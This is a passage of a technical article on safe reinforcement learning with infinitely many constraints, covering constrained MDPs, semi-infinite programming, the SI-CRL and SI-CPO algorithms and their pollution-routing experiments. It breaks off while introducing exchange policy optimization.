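# Safe decision-making under infinitely many constraints that vary across environments and are unknown in advance

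## Constrained decision problems and how their constraints become infinite in number

Safe decision-making under constraints is a problem in optimisation and in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping quantities such as energy use or pollution within limits. In the textbook version, the designer specifies a handful of limits beforehand. In practice, a limit may apply at every point of a map, for every possible value of an unmeasured quantity, or in every place where the agent might have to work. The number of constraints is then infinite, and the agent may not know them when it starts.

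Most work on the subject begins with the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted value is

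$$V_r^\pi(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

the expected total of all future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $u$ on the cost's expected total, which has the same form as the value:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(\mu) \le u.$$

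A problem can have several such costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it satisfies every limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car driving to a charging station, where the cost is the energy the car uses and the limit is the charge in its battery.

### The occupancy measure

Value is not a linear function of the policy, because a change to the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the other states. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure

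$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shares add up to 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless run has a total discounted length of 10 steps, so a pair with a share of 0.2 accounts for two of them, and if that pair costs 0.5 a step it adds 1 to the total cost. Summing over all pairs gives

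$$V_r^\pi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad V_c^\pi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are now linear in $\nu$. It remains to make sure that $\nu$ belongs to some real policy, and for that the time spent in each state must match the time flowing into it:

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\nu(s',a').$$

This is linear too, so the whole CMDP becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves well. Dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by its total over all actions in state $s$ gives the policy $\pi(a|s)$.

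The best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes, whereas an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action per state. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), for example, each move left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move right ends both. Suppose expected damage may be at most $c$. A policy with a fixed action would either always go left, which breaks the limit, or never go left, which earns nothing. The best policy that does not depend on the past goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$, which makes the expected damage exactly $c$.

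### Three routes to infinitely many constraints

Give every constraint a label $y$, its index, and call the set of all labels $Y$. The problem is then to maximise $V_r^\pi(\mu)$ subject to

$$V_{c_y}^\pi(\mu) \le u_y \quad \text{for every } y \in Y.$$

If $Y$ is finite, this is an ordinary CMDP. If $Y$ is continuous, it is a semi-infinite programme, which has finitely many variables (the entries of $\nu$) but infinitely many constraints. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) named this model the SICMDP in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*.

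$Y$ can be continuous because a limit applies at every place or time. In one example, a ship has to finish its voyage quickly while keeping its cumulative pollution below a threshold at every point of a region. Here $Y$ is the region, and the threshold may differ from point to point.

A second way to get infinitely many constraints is to require a limit to hold for every possible value of an unmeasured quantity. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an underwater drone whose energy use depends on the current, salinity and temperature of the water, none of which it knows in advance. Its total energy use must stay within its battery's capacity for every combination of the three. The mathematics is the same as for the ship, with a set of possible conditions in place of a set of locations. In the formula, however, water conditions affect only the drone's energy use. A current strong enough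 to push the drone off course would also change the transition probabilities, which would make it a different problem.

The third route to infinitely many constraints is to impose a limit in every environment the agent may meet. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must keep a safe distance from obstacles whatever the road surface, the weather or the state of its components. The constraints are indexed by the transition probabilities $P$, and the policy must satisfy $V_c^{\pi,P}(\mu) \le u$ for every $P$ in some set $\mathcal{P}$.

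That change undoes much of the benefit of the occupancy measure. The same policy takes a car to different states on ice than on a dry road, so each environment has its own $\nu$, and the requirement that all of them come from one policy is not linear. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed how much harder this makes the problem in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. When only the cost function varies, the problem stays convex in a single occupancy measure, so every local optimum is also a global one. When the transition probabilities vary too and there are several costs to limit, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. It remains NP-hard if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption that makes the unconstrained problem tractable.

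They also built an example with three states, two actions and two environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so a method that improves policies in small steps gets stuck near it. These results overturned several published claims, including the main theorem of the 2024 paper, which now carries an erratum. The problem stays convex with a continuum of cost limits over one set of dynamics, while just two environments can make it nonconvex, so the infinite number of constraints is not in itself the greatest difficulty.

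### What the agent may not know

The most familiar unknown is the transition probabilities. The agent can estimate them from records of what happened after each action, and its uncertainty shrinks as the records grow. But if the agent must be safe in every environment, learning more about one does not reduce the number of others in which it must be safe.

The cost function may also be unknown, and records of movement alone do not reveal it. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) observe that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them, and that the logs of a working system contain very few violations to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with the case where both the cost function and its limit are unknown.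 The two are then hard to determine separately, because doubling every cost and the limit leaves the same policies feasible. The inferred pair only needs to allow and forbid the same behaviour as the true pair.

Sometimes the costs are clear but the limit on them is undecided. For these cases, budgeted MDPs, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe as an extension of CMDPs, learn a policy as a function of the limit. The user then compares the reward achievable at each level of cost and picks a level.

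Finally, the agent may have a perfect model of every environment and still not know which one it is in. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) studies finite collections of MDPs that share their states but differ in their transitions. The agent's history is evidence about which environment it is in, so a good policy may need memory. Even the smallest policy that works can need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

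### Averages, single steps and probabilities

A CMDP limits an average over many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish), so individual episodes can exceed the limit. In the left-right problem with a limit of 5, the randomising policy goes left with probability 5/6. About 17% of its episodes end with no damage, and about 13% end with more than twice the limit. A policy that counts its moves, goes left exactly five times and then turns right earns the same expected reward, and its damage is 5 in every episode.

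The SICMDP has the same weakness, because each of its infinitely many constraints limits an average. A ship that satisfies all of them can still pollute some stretch of water too heavily on a particular voyage.

Stricter limits require the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ to stay below a threshold at every step $t$, with probability 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a limit on the total cost of every episode can also take this form if we track the remaining budget. For example, an electric car never overdraws its battery if, at each step, it uses no more than the charge it has left. The agent's observations must then include the remaining charge.

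A limit on a probability sits between the two. It might require that the chance of entering an unsafe state at any time during an episode be at most $\delta$. This is awkward to optimise directly, because it concerns the whole episode at once, and the usual approach replaces it with something additive. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

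$$\Pr(\text{some step is unsafe}) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below $\delta$ therefore meets the original limit, but a policy can meet the original limit without keeping the expected number below $\delta$. Suppose a policy spends ten steps in the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Its chance of entering the region is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so a designer who set $\delta = 0.05$ would reject it needlessly.

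*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, uses this substitution. Over an episode with steps 0 to $T$, each unsafe state has a cost of $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe state has a cost of $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. The expected total cost equals the expected number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so requiring it to be at most zero enforces the probability limit. Discounting weakens this result slightly, by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which a somewhat stricter cost corrects.

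It also matters when a limit begins to apply. Many algorithms produce a feasible policy by the end of training but break the limits along the way, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real machine. Safe exploration requires every policy tried on the real system to be feasible. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) adopt this standard in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* for an agent with unknown dynamics. Nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge, so they assume that at least one policy stays inside the limit, with some margin, under every model that is plausible at the outset. Their limit is still on expected cost, so "safe in every episode" means that each episode's policy keeps its average cost within the limit.

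### Worst-case and PAC guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every model in a stated set, however unlikely, but no model outside it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible, for instance because they are consistent with past data. A designer can enlarge the set as a precaution, but the policy must then work for increasingly unlikely models, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark that solutions of this kind tend to be overly conservative.

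A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") makes two allowances instead. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data drawn, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. The $\delta$ covers the chance that the data were misleading, and the $\varepsilon$ covers the imprecision that remains even when they were not. For one of Zhang and colleagues' algorithms, given a simulator that can sample any state and action on request, the amount of data needed grows as

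$$\frac{|S|^2|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times the data.

Many methods combine the two. Vignola and colleagues want a policy that is safe under the worst plausible model, but that optimisation is intractable, so they draw a finite number $M$ of random models and require the policy to meet slightly tightened safety limits in all of them. This works if at least one drawn model is close to the true one. If a single draw is close with probability $p$, then all $M$ miss with probability $(1-p)^M$. For $p = 1\%$, about 300 draws reduce the chance of missing to 5%. The bound in their analysis has the same form, but $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so the required $M$ can be very large. In their experiments, far fewer draws than the bound requires were enough.

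The $\delta$ in a PAC guarantee concerns the data that the designer happened to collect. The violation risk is a separate quantity, the probability that a policy will miss its stated performance in a newly drawn environment.

### Covering numbers

A computer cannot check infinitely many constraints one at a time, but if neighbouring constraints are similar, it can check a finite selection and bound the error for the constraints in between. The number it needs to check is the covering number of the constraint set, which is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover the set.

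If $Y$ is the interval from 0 to 1 and we check ten points spaced 0.1 apart, starting at 0.05, then every index is within 0.05 of a checked one. The same spacing in each direction requires $10 \times 10 = 100$ points for a square and $10^6$ for a six-dimensional cube. A region of the sea has only two or three dimensions, but a list of unmeasured conditions can easily have six.

Suppose that moving the index by a distance $d$ changes neither the cost of a step nor the limit by more than $Ld$. Then a policy that meets the limits at all the checked points exceeds the limit anywhere else by at most

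$$L\,d\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+1\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest checked point. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the grid above, this comes to 0.55, on a total cost that can be as high as 10 if each step costs at most 1. Cutting it to a tenth requires a grid ten times finer, which means ten times as many points in one dimension and a million times as many in six. Choosing the points cleverly helps in practice, but the dimension is hard to remove from the theory. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds for their algorithm that adds constraints one by one still has the dimension of $Y$ as an exponent.

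Sets of environments can also have covers. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) uses a finite collection of CMDPs such that a newly drawn task lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving out the rarest tasks can make the collection much smaller, but those tasks are then not guaranteed to lie within $\varepsilon$ of any CMDP in it.

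### An early experiment with few environments

Without a cover or some other argument of this kind, success in the environments an agent has trained on is weak evidence about the rest. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this on five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one cell of lava. Agents earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava. After training on a limited number of grids, they had one attempt at each of a set of new grids, which had the same rules and were drawn from the same distribution. Agents that were perfect in training still walked into the lava in some of the new grids. A standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) did so even after training on 1,000 grids.

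Averaging nine separately trained networks considerably reduced these failures, as did adding a "blocker", a classifier that blocked actions it classified as catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than agents without it, probably because it also blocked harmless moves. In CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin, combining five agents brought no significant improvement. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this was because a bad jump in CoinRun leads to the lava only several steps later, when the agent can no longer avoid it. Disagreement among the five agents did help predict a fall one step ahead, enough to be useful in deciding when to call for human help, but it helped less over longer horizons and for agents trained on more levels.

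These experiments penalized lava through the reward and gave the agents no explicit constraint. With a CMDP, the designer would have stated the constraint separately from the reward, but would still have had to find a policy that satisfied it in untested grids.

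## Limiting pollution at every point of a region

A ship that must keep its pollution below a limit at every point of a region faces infinitely many constraints, but it has only one set of dynamics, and its designer can specify every constraint. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the SICMDP for such problems, along with SI-CRL, an algorithm that suits small, tabular cases. Their 2023 extension added SI-CPO, which can work with neural networks. The journal version, *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), tightened some of the bounds and renamed SI-CRL "SI-CMBRL", the name later papers use.

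### The model

An SICMDP has nine parts:

$$M = \langle S, A, Y, P, r, c, u, \mu, \gamma\rangle.$$

The model adds three elements to the six of an ordinary MDP: the index set $Y$, the costs $c$ and the limits $u$. $Y$ is a closed and bounded set of points with $m$ coordinates each, so $m = 2$ for a map. For every index $y$, the function $c_y(s,a)$ gives a cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action, and $u_y$ is the limit on the expected discounted total of that cost. For the ship, $c_y(s,a)$ is the pollution that reaches point $y$ while the ship is at $s$, and $u_y$ is the amount that $y$ can tolerate. The policy must maximise reward while satisfying $V_{c_y}^\pi(\mu) \le u_y$ for all $y \in Y$.

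The same form covers quantities that must stay high. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a mobile network operator wants to minimize the cost of maintaining its cell sites while keeping cumulative capacity above a threshold at every place it serves. Reversing the signs turns these lower limits into upper limits. The index $y$ can also range over plausible versions of a cost function that somebody wrote by hand and may have got wrong. The policy must then satisfy the constraint for every version.

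With the occupancy measure $\nu$ in place of the policy, the limits become

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c_y(s,a) \le u_y \quad \text{for all } y \in Y,$$

and the rest is the linear programme for an ordinary CMDP. There are still only $|S||A|$ unknowns, but there is now one inequality for each of infinitely many points, which makes this a linear semi-infinite programme.

### Semi-infinite programming and the exchange method

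Zhang and colleagues trace semi-infinite programming back to a 1934 paper by Evgeny Remez on approximating functions by polynomials. The task is to choose a polynomial's finitely many coefficients so that its error stays small at every point of an interval. Engineers and economists have since used the same mathematics in signal processing and finance. Semi-infinite programmes still lack the reliable general-purpose solvers that exist for ordinary linear programmes.

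The obvious workaround is naive discretisation, which enforces the constraints only on a fixed grid of indices. Zhang and colleagues object that this ignores the designer's knowledge that the constraint changes continuously with $y$. The solver treats the grid points as unrelated constraints, and the designer has to choose them before knowing where violations will occur.

The exchange method chooses the points as it goes:

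1. Solve the problem with a few constraints.
2. Find the index whose limit the solution exceeds by the most.
3. If the excess is within the tolerance $\eta$, stop.
4. Otherwise add that constraint and solve again.

A short list of constraints should be enough. *A method for pricing American options using semi-infinite linear programming* (2011), which applies the same technique to finance, cites a reduction theorem showing that a linear semi-infinite programme with $n$ unknowns needs at most $n$ of its infinitely many constraints to determine the solution. The theorem does not identify these constraints, so the method has to search for them.

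Two features of the search matter for safety. First, each round leaves out some constraints, so its solution earns at least as much reward as the true optimum but usually breaks some of the limits. Stopping early therefore usually gives an unsafe policy. Second, step 2 is itself an optimisation problem over the whole of $Y$, and it can have many local peaks. *Deterministic and Stochastic Accelerated Gradient Method for Convex Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2023) identifies this repeated search as the method's computational weakness.

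### A small worked example

Take a problem with one state and two actions, and let $y$ run from 0 to 1. The first action costs $y$ per step and the second costs $1-y$. The average cost per step may be at most 0.6 for every $y$, and only the first action earns reward. If the agent takes the first action a share $x$ of the time, its average cost at index $y$ is

$$xy + (1-x)(1-y).$$

Suppose the designer uses a grid containing only the midpoint, $y = 0.5$. Both actions cost 0.5 there, so every policy satisfies the constraint there, and the best policy on this grid always takes the first action. That policy's cost at $y = 1$ is 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.4.

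The exchange method can start from the same midpoint and needs one more constraint:

| Round | Constraints enforced | Share of the first action | Worst index | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y = 0.5$ | 100% | $y = 1$ | 0.4 |
| 2 | $y = 0.5$ and $y = 1$ | 60% | $y = 1$ | 0 |

At $y = 1$ the cost is $x$, so the added constraint caps the first action at 60%. The cost at any other index is then $0.4 + 0.2y$, which never exceeds 0.6, so the method stops with the exact optimum.

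A finer grid would shrink the error without removing it. With two points, at 0.25 and 0.75, the agent could take the first action 70% of the time and would exceed the limit at $y=1$ by 0.1. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 0.95, the excess falls to about 0.011. A grid that included $y=1$ would give the right answer, and in this example the ends of the interval are clearly the places to check. On a map, the worst point depends on the route, which the designer is still trying to find.

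### SI-CRL: estimate a model, then exchange

In the example the transition probabilities were trivial. SI-CRL handles the case where the agent must learn them from a fixed set of records, each giving a state, an action and the state that followed. It first estimates each probability by counting:

$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ in } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{number of times the agent took } a \text{ in } s}.$$

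SI-CRL builds an "optimistic set" containing every transition model close enough to $\hat P$ to be plausible. Putting only $\hat P$ into the linear programme would be simpler, but a small error in the estimate can leave the programme with no feasible policy even though the real problem has one. Standard statistical inequalities determine how close a model must be. If 300 of 1,000 trials of an action led to a certain state, for example, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability within about 0.05 of 0.3, with 99% confidence. SI-CRL also computes a second bound, which is tighter for probabilities near 0 or 1, and uses the smaller of the two.

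The algorithm then chooses a policy and a model from the set together to maximize reward while meeting every limit. With high probability, the set contains the true model. In that case the problem has a solution, because the true model paired with its optimal policy is a feasible choice.

Choosing both at once would normally spoil the linearity, since the unknown transition probabilities multiply the unknown occupancy measure. SI-CRL avoids this with a finer set of unknowns, $z(s,a,s')$, the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then landing in $s'$. The requirement that the model stay within a distance $d$ of the estimate becomes

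$$\big(\hat P(s'|s,a) - d\big)\sum_x z(s,a,x) \;\le\; z(s,a,s') \;\le\; \big(\hat P(s'|s,a) + d\big)\sum_x z(s,a,x),$$

where $d$ can differ from one transition to the next. These inequalities are linear in $z$, at the price of $|S|^2|A|$ unknowns instead of $|S||A|$.

The remaining steps of SI-CRL are the exchange method. It starts with one index $y_0$, solves the linear programme, and searches for the worst index, the one whose constraint is most violated. It then either stops or adds that index and solves again. Summing the final $z$ over $s'$ gives an occupancy measure, which determines the policy. If the costs are concave in $y$ and the limits are convex, an ascent method can find the worst index. Otherwise, SI-CRL can sample random points from $Y$ and keep the worst.

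Optimism is an odd principle for a safety method, because the policy only has to meet the limits under the most favorable plausible model. A robust method would require it to meet them under the least favorable one. The optimistic method still protects the user because the set of plausible models shrinks as the data grow, which bounds how far the true environment can differ from the favorable model. A cautious designer could lower every limit by the size of that error, provided some policy still satisfies the lowered limits.

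The method also assumes that a feasible policy exists. Zhang and colleagues warn that the algorithm may run forever if there is none. Their pseudocode sets a maximum number of rounds, but an algorithm that reaches it returns its latest policy, which may still exceed limits by more than the tolerance.

### More dimensions need more rounds but no more data

Zhang and colleagues prove that SI-CRL comes within $\varepsilon$ of the solution of its optimistic problem after a number of rounds of order

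$$\left[\frac{\mathrm{diam}(Y)\,|S|^2|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right]^m,$$

where $\mathrm{diam}(Y)$ is the width of the index set. If the bracket equals 100, the bound is 10,000 rounds in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

The proof bounds the number of indices the method can add. Suppose that moving $y$ by a distance $h$ changes the excess over the limit by at most $\beta h$. Whenever SI-CRL adds an index, the current policy exceeds the limit there by more than $\varepsilon$ but satisfies the limits at all the indices added before. The new index must therefore lie more than $\varepsilon/\beta$ from every old one, so balls of radius $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ around the indices do not overlap. Only a limited number of such balls fit into $Y$, which limits the number of rounds.

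In the worked example, $\beta$ is at most 1, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the list can hold at most ten indices, and the method needed two. The limit of ten is for the worst case, in which each new index lands as close to the old ones as the rules allow. That would require an index set with many narrow trouble spots that are found one after another.

The bound is also large partly because the estimate of $\beta$ is larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues use $2|S|^2|A|L/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the rate at which costs and limits change with $y$. But the entries of $z$ are shares of time and add up to 1, so $L/(1-\gamma) + L$ is enough. For eight states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, this reduces the estimate from $5{,}120L$ to $11L$, though the exponent $m$ in the bound stays the same.

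Naive discretisation needs a grid of the same exponential size, and Zhang and colleagues concede that SI-CRL is no better in theory. They found it far more efficient in experiments and suspect that their bound is loose. The reduction theorem gives some support to this suspicion, since the number of constraints that matter at the solution is at most the number of unknowns, whatever the dimension of $Y$. However, the theorem does not limit how many constraints the method tries before reaching the solution.

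The bound on the amount of data, by contrast, does not include $Y$. SI-CRL has infinitely many constraints, but their costs and limits are known functions, so the agent only has to estimate the transition probabilities. With a good model of where a policy will take the ship, it can compute the pollution at any number of points on the map without more data. If the agent also had to measure how pollution spreads, it would need data about every part of the region.

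The quantity of data can still be large. Suppose that each action has at most two possible outcomes, and that a simulator supplies $n_0$ samples for every pair of state and action. With probability at least $1 - 2|S|^2|A|\delta$, the exact optimistic policy exceeds each limit by at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n_0(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

and its reward falls short of the optimum by at most twice that. With eight states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible total cost is 10. To guarantee an excess of no more than 0.5, with 95% confidence, the formula requires about six million samples of each pair.

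If an action has more than two outcomes, the proof replaces each such action with a binary tree of fictitious states, which raises the bound by a factor of roughly $|S||A|$. If the data come from existing records instead of a simulator, the bound is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest state-action pair, so even long records are of little use if some action hardly ever occurs in them.

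Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested these predictions on a problem with two states and two actions whose best policy they had fixed in advance. Averaged over 30 repeats, SI-CRL's error fell towards zero as the dataset grew, and the data it needed grew in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, as predicted. The algorithm's main limitation, they acknowledged, is that it works only for problems small enough to tabulate, and only with a good dataset.

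### SI-CPO: alternate between reward and the worst constraint

A ship's position is a continuous quantity, so there is no table of states from which to build a linear programme. SI-CPO instead adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its total cost at the indices under consideration.
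2. Search for the index with the largest excess over its limit.
3. If that excess is at most $\eta$, put the policy in a "good set" and change $\theta$ to increase reward.
4. If it is more than $\eta$, change $\theta$ to reduce the cost at that one index.

After the last iteration, SI-CPO draws a policy at random from the good set and returns it.

In the worked example, an agent that starts by always taking the first action finds that it exceeds the limit most at $y = 1$, by 0.4. It then shifts step by step towards the second action until the share of the first falls to $0.6 + \eta$. After that, updates that increase reward raise the share and updates that reduce the violation lower it, so it stays close to $0.6 + \eta$. SI-CPO is not a method of safe exploration, because the policies it tries at the start are well outside the limits.

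The alternation comes from cooperative stochastic approximation, a technique that *Corporative Stochastic Approximation with Random Constraint Sampling for Semi-Infinite Programming* (2018) applies to infinitely many constraints. CRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, already used it for finitely many constraints. SI-CPO with a fixed grid in step 2 is the same as CRPO, so CRPO on a grid is a natural baseline for the experiments.

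Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds for a version that uses natural policy gradients, a standard way of choosing the update. With high probability, the policies in the good set have an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and none exceeds any limit by more than $2\varepsilon$. Both bounds have an extra term because the network or other function that represents the policy is imperfect. This term includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, about 32 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so even a slight imperfection can weaken the guarantee considerably.

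The number of iterations is of order $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 2023 version had $(1-\gamma)^6$ in the denominator, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ the revision cut the bound by a factor of 10,000. The dimension $m$ appears in neither formula but still matters in step 2, where the random search needs a number of points that grows exponentially with $m$ to be sure of coming close to the worst index. Zhang and colleagues again concede that random points are no better than a fixed grid in this respect. The data needed in step 1 grow much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $m$, because every simulated run gives a cost estimate for every index.

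A different team, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), objects in *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* that guarantees of this kind are only averaged and probabilistic. The reward guarantee is indeed an average, so a single policy drawn from the good set may earn much less. The bound on violations covers each policy in the set, but it too holds only with high probability, and only if the search in step 2 works.

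### Sewage: nine chosen points against a nine-point grid

The first test problem has eight sewage outfalls in a square region, only one of which is active at a time. The state is the active outfall, and the agent can keep it running or switch to a neighbour, which incurs a penalty. An outfall at $s$ pollutes point $y$ by $1/(1+\|y-s\|^2)$ per step, where $\|y-s\|$ is the distance between them. The limit at each point is the pollution that choosing actions uniformly at random would cause there, plus one part in a million. The sewage setting is mostly illustrative, as Zhang and colleagues drew the positions, rewards and transition probabilities at random.

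The experiment compared SI-CRL, which selects the points where it applies the pollution limits, with an existing CMDP algorithm that applies them on a fixed grid. Both had enough data to make errors in the transition model negligible. With nine points each, SI-CRL's policy broke the limits far less than the baseline's. Over 100 random seeds, SI-CRL also needed far fewer constraints to reach the same error, measured as the larger of the reward shortfall and the worst violation.

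It also took less time, even though it solved a series of linear programmes and the baseline solved only one. Zhang and colleagues explain that when one constraint is added, a solver can start from the previous solution, which is much faster than starting afresh.

Comparing nine points with nine makes SI-CRL look better than it should in one respect, because it scanned a grid of 100,000 points to find each new constraint, while the baseline used only its nine. SI-CRL's achievement here was to keep the linear programme small while checking the region finely, which is possible because checking a point takes much less computation than enforcing the constraint there. A grid of 100,000 points has about 316 along each side in two dimensions but fewer than seven in six dimensions, where the scan could easily miss the worst index.

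SI-CPO faced the same problem, with CRPO on fixed grids as the baseline. In each iteration SI-CPO checked 100 fresh random points, and over 20 seeds its error fell in fewer iterations than with any of the fixed grids. Each iteration was also quicker:

| Method | Points checked per iteration | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| SI-CPO | 100, drawn afresh | 0.19 |
| Fixed grid | 250 | 0.23 |
| Fixed grid | 500 | 0.30 |
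| Fixed grid | 1,000 | 0.45 |

The times are about 0.16 seconds plus 0.3 milliseconds per point. SI-CPO is therefore as fast as expected for a method that checks 100 points, and a fixed grid of 100 should be just as fast. Its faster convergence is more interesting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drawing new points in each iteration reduces the bias of a fixed grid, which misses the same places every time. Over the 10,000 iterations of a run, SI-CPO can check a million different points.

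The experiment depended on a simulator that needed little compute, because each cost estimate averaged 100,000 simulated runs of 100 steps. No operator of a real sewage system could carry out that many runs for even one estimate.

### Routing a ship around a reserve

The second problem has the continuous states that SI-CPO was designed for. A ship crosses a unit square from one corner to the opposite one, moving 0.1 per step and choosing its heading each time. It loses a little reward at every step, more when it is far from its destination, and gains 5 on arrival. In the centre lies an ecologically sensitive point. A ship at $s$ pollutes point $y$ by $e^{-20\|y-s\|}$ per step, and the limit at $y$ is

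$$u_y = 0.015 + 0.005\,e^{20\|y-\text{centre}\|}.$$

The pollution limit is 0.02 at the centre, about 0.29 at a distance of 0.2, and over 100 at a distance of 0.5, where it no longer restricts the ship. The shortest route runs straight across the centre and would leave about 1.2 units of pollution there, nearly sixty times the limit. The ship therefore has to take the shortest detour that keeps pollution within the limit.

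Zhang and colleagues used a version of SI-CPO called SI-CPPO. It uses neural networks to represent the policy and estimate future rewards and costs, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to make the updates. It replaces the random search with a local optimiser that looks for the point where pollution is highest relative to its limit. If the optimiser fails to converge, SI-CPPO checks 100 random points instead. The baseline was CRPO with the same kind of networks and fixed grids of 250, 500 and 1,000 points.

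SI-CPPO found an efficient route that met the pollution limits, while the baseline's route broke them even with 1,000 points. Over 20 seeds, SI-CPPO converged quickly, whereas the baselines learned slowly and their results fluctuated. SI-CPPO was not notably faster per iteration in this problem, taking 11.4 seconds against 8.9 to 11.8 for the baselines.

Gaps in the grid can explain some of the baseline's poor performance. Pollution here falls by half within 0.035 of the ship. On a square grid of 1,000 points, the ship can be 0.022 from the nearest checked point, where its pollution is already 36% below the peak. The place where the limit is tightest also moves with the route, so no fixed set of points is right for every policy the agent tries. But denser grids have smaller gaps and should have done clearly better, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that simply adding points did not help.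 The baselines' unstable training probably contributed too.

The proofs for SI-CPO do not extend to this experiment because they assume finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, whereas the ship's positions are continuous and its rewards and costs are undiscounted. With $\gamma = 1$, every bound that divides by $1-\gamma$ becomes infinite. SI-CPPO also returns its last policy, which may not have passed the tolerance check, instead of drawing one from the good set. The evidence for its safety is therefore the violations measured on this one task. In a modified version of the task, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that SI-CPPO's routes still broke some of the limits.

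## Adding and dropping constraints during training

SI-CPPO, the neural-network method from the ship-routing experiment, corrects one violated constraint at a time and keeps no record of the others. Exchange policy optimization (EPO), which Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed in November 2025, keeps a short list of constraints and trains the policy on the whole list at once. EPO addresses the same model, the SICMDP of Zhang and colleagues, and extends the exchange method from linear programmes to neural networks.

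EPO starts with a policy trained on a few constraints, and then repeats four steps:

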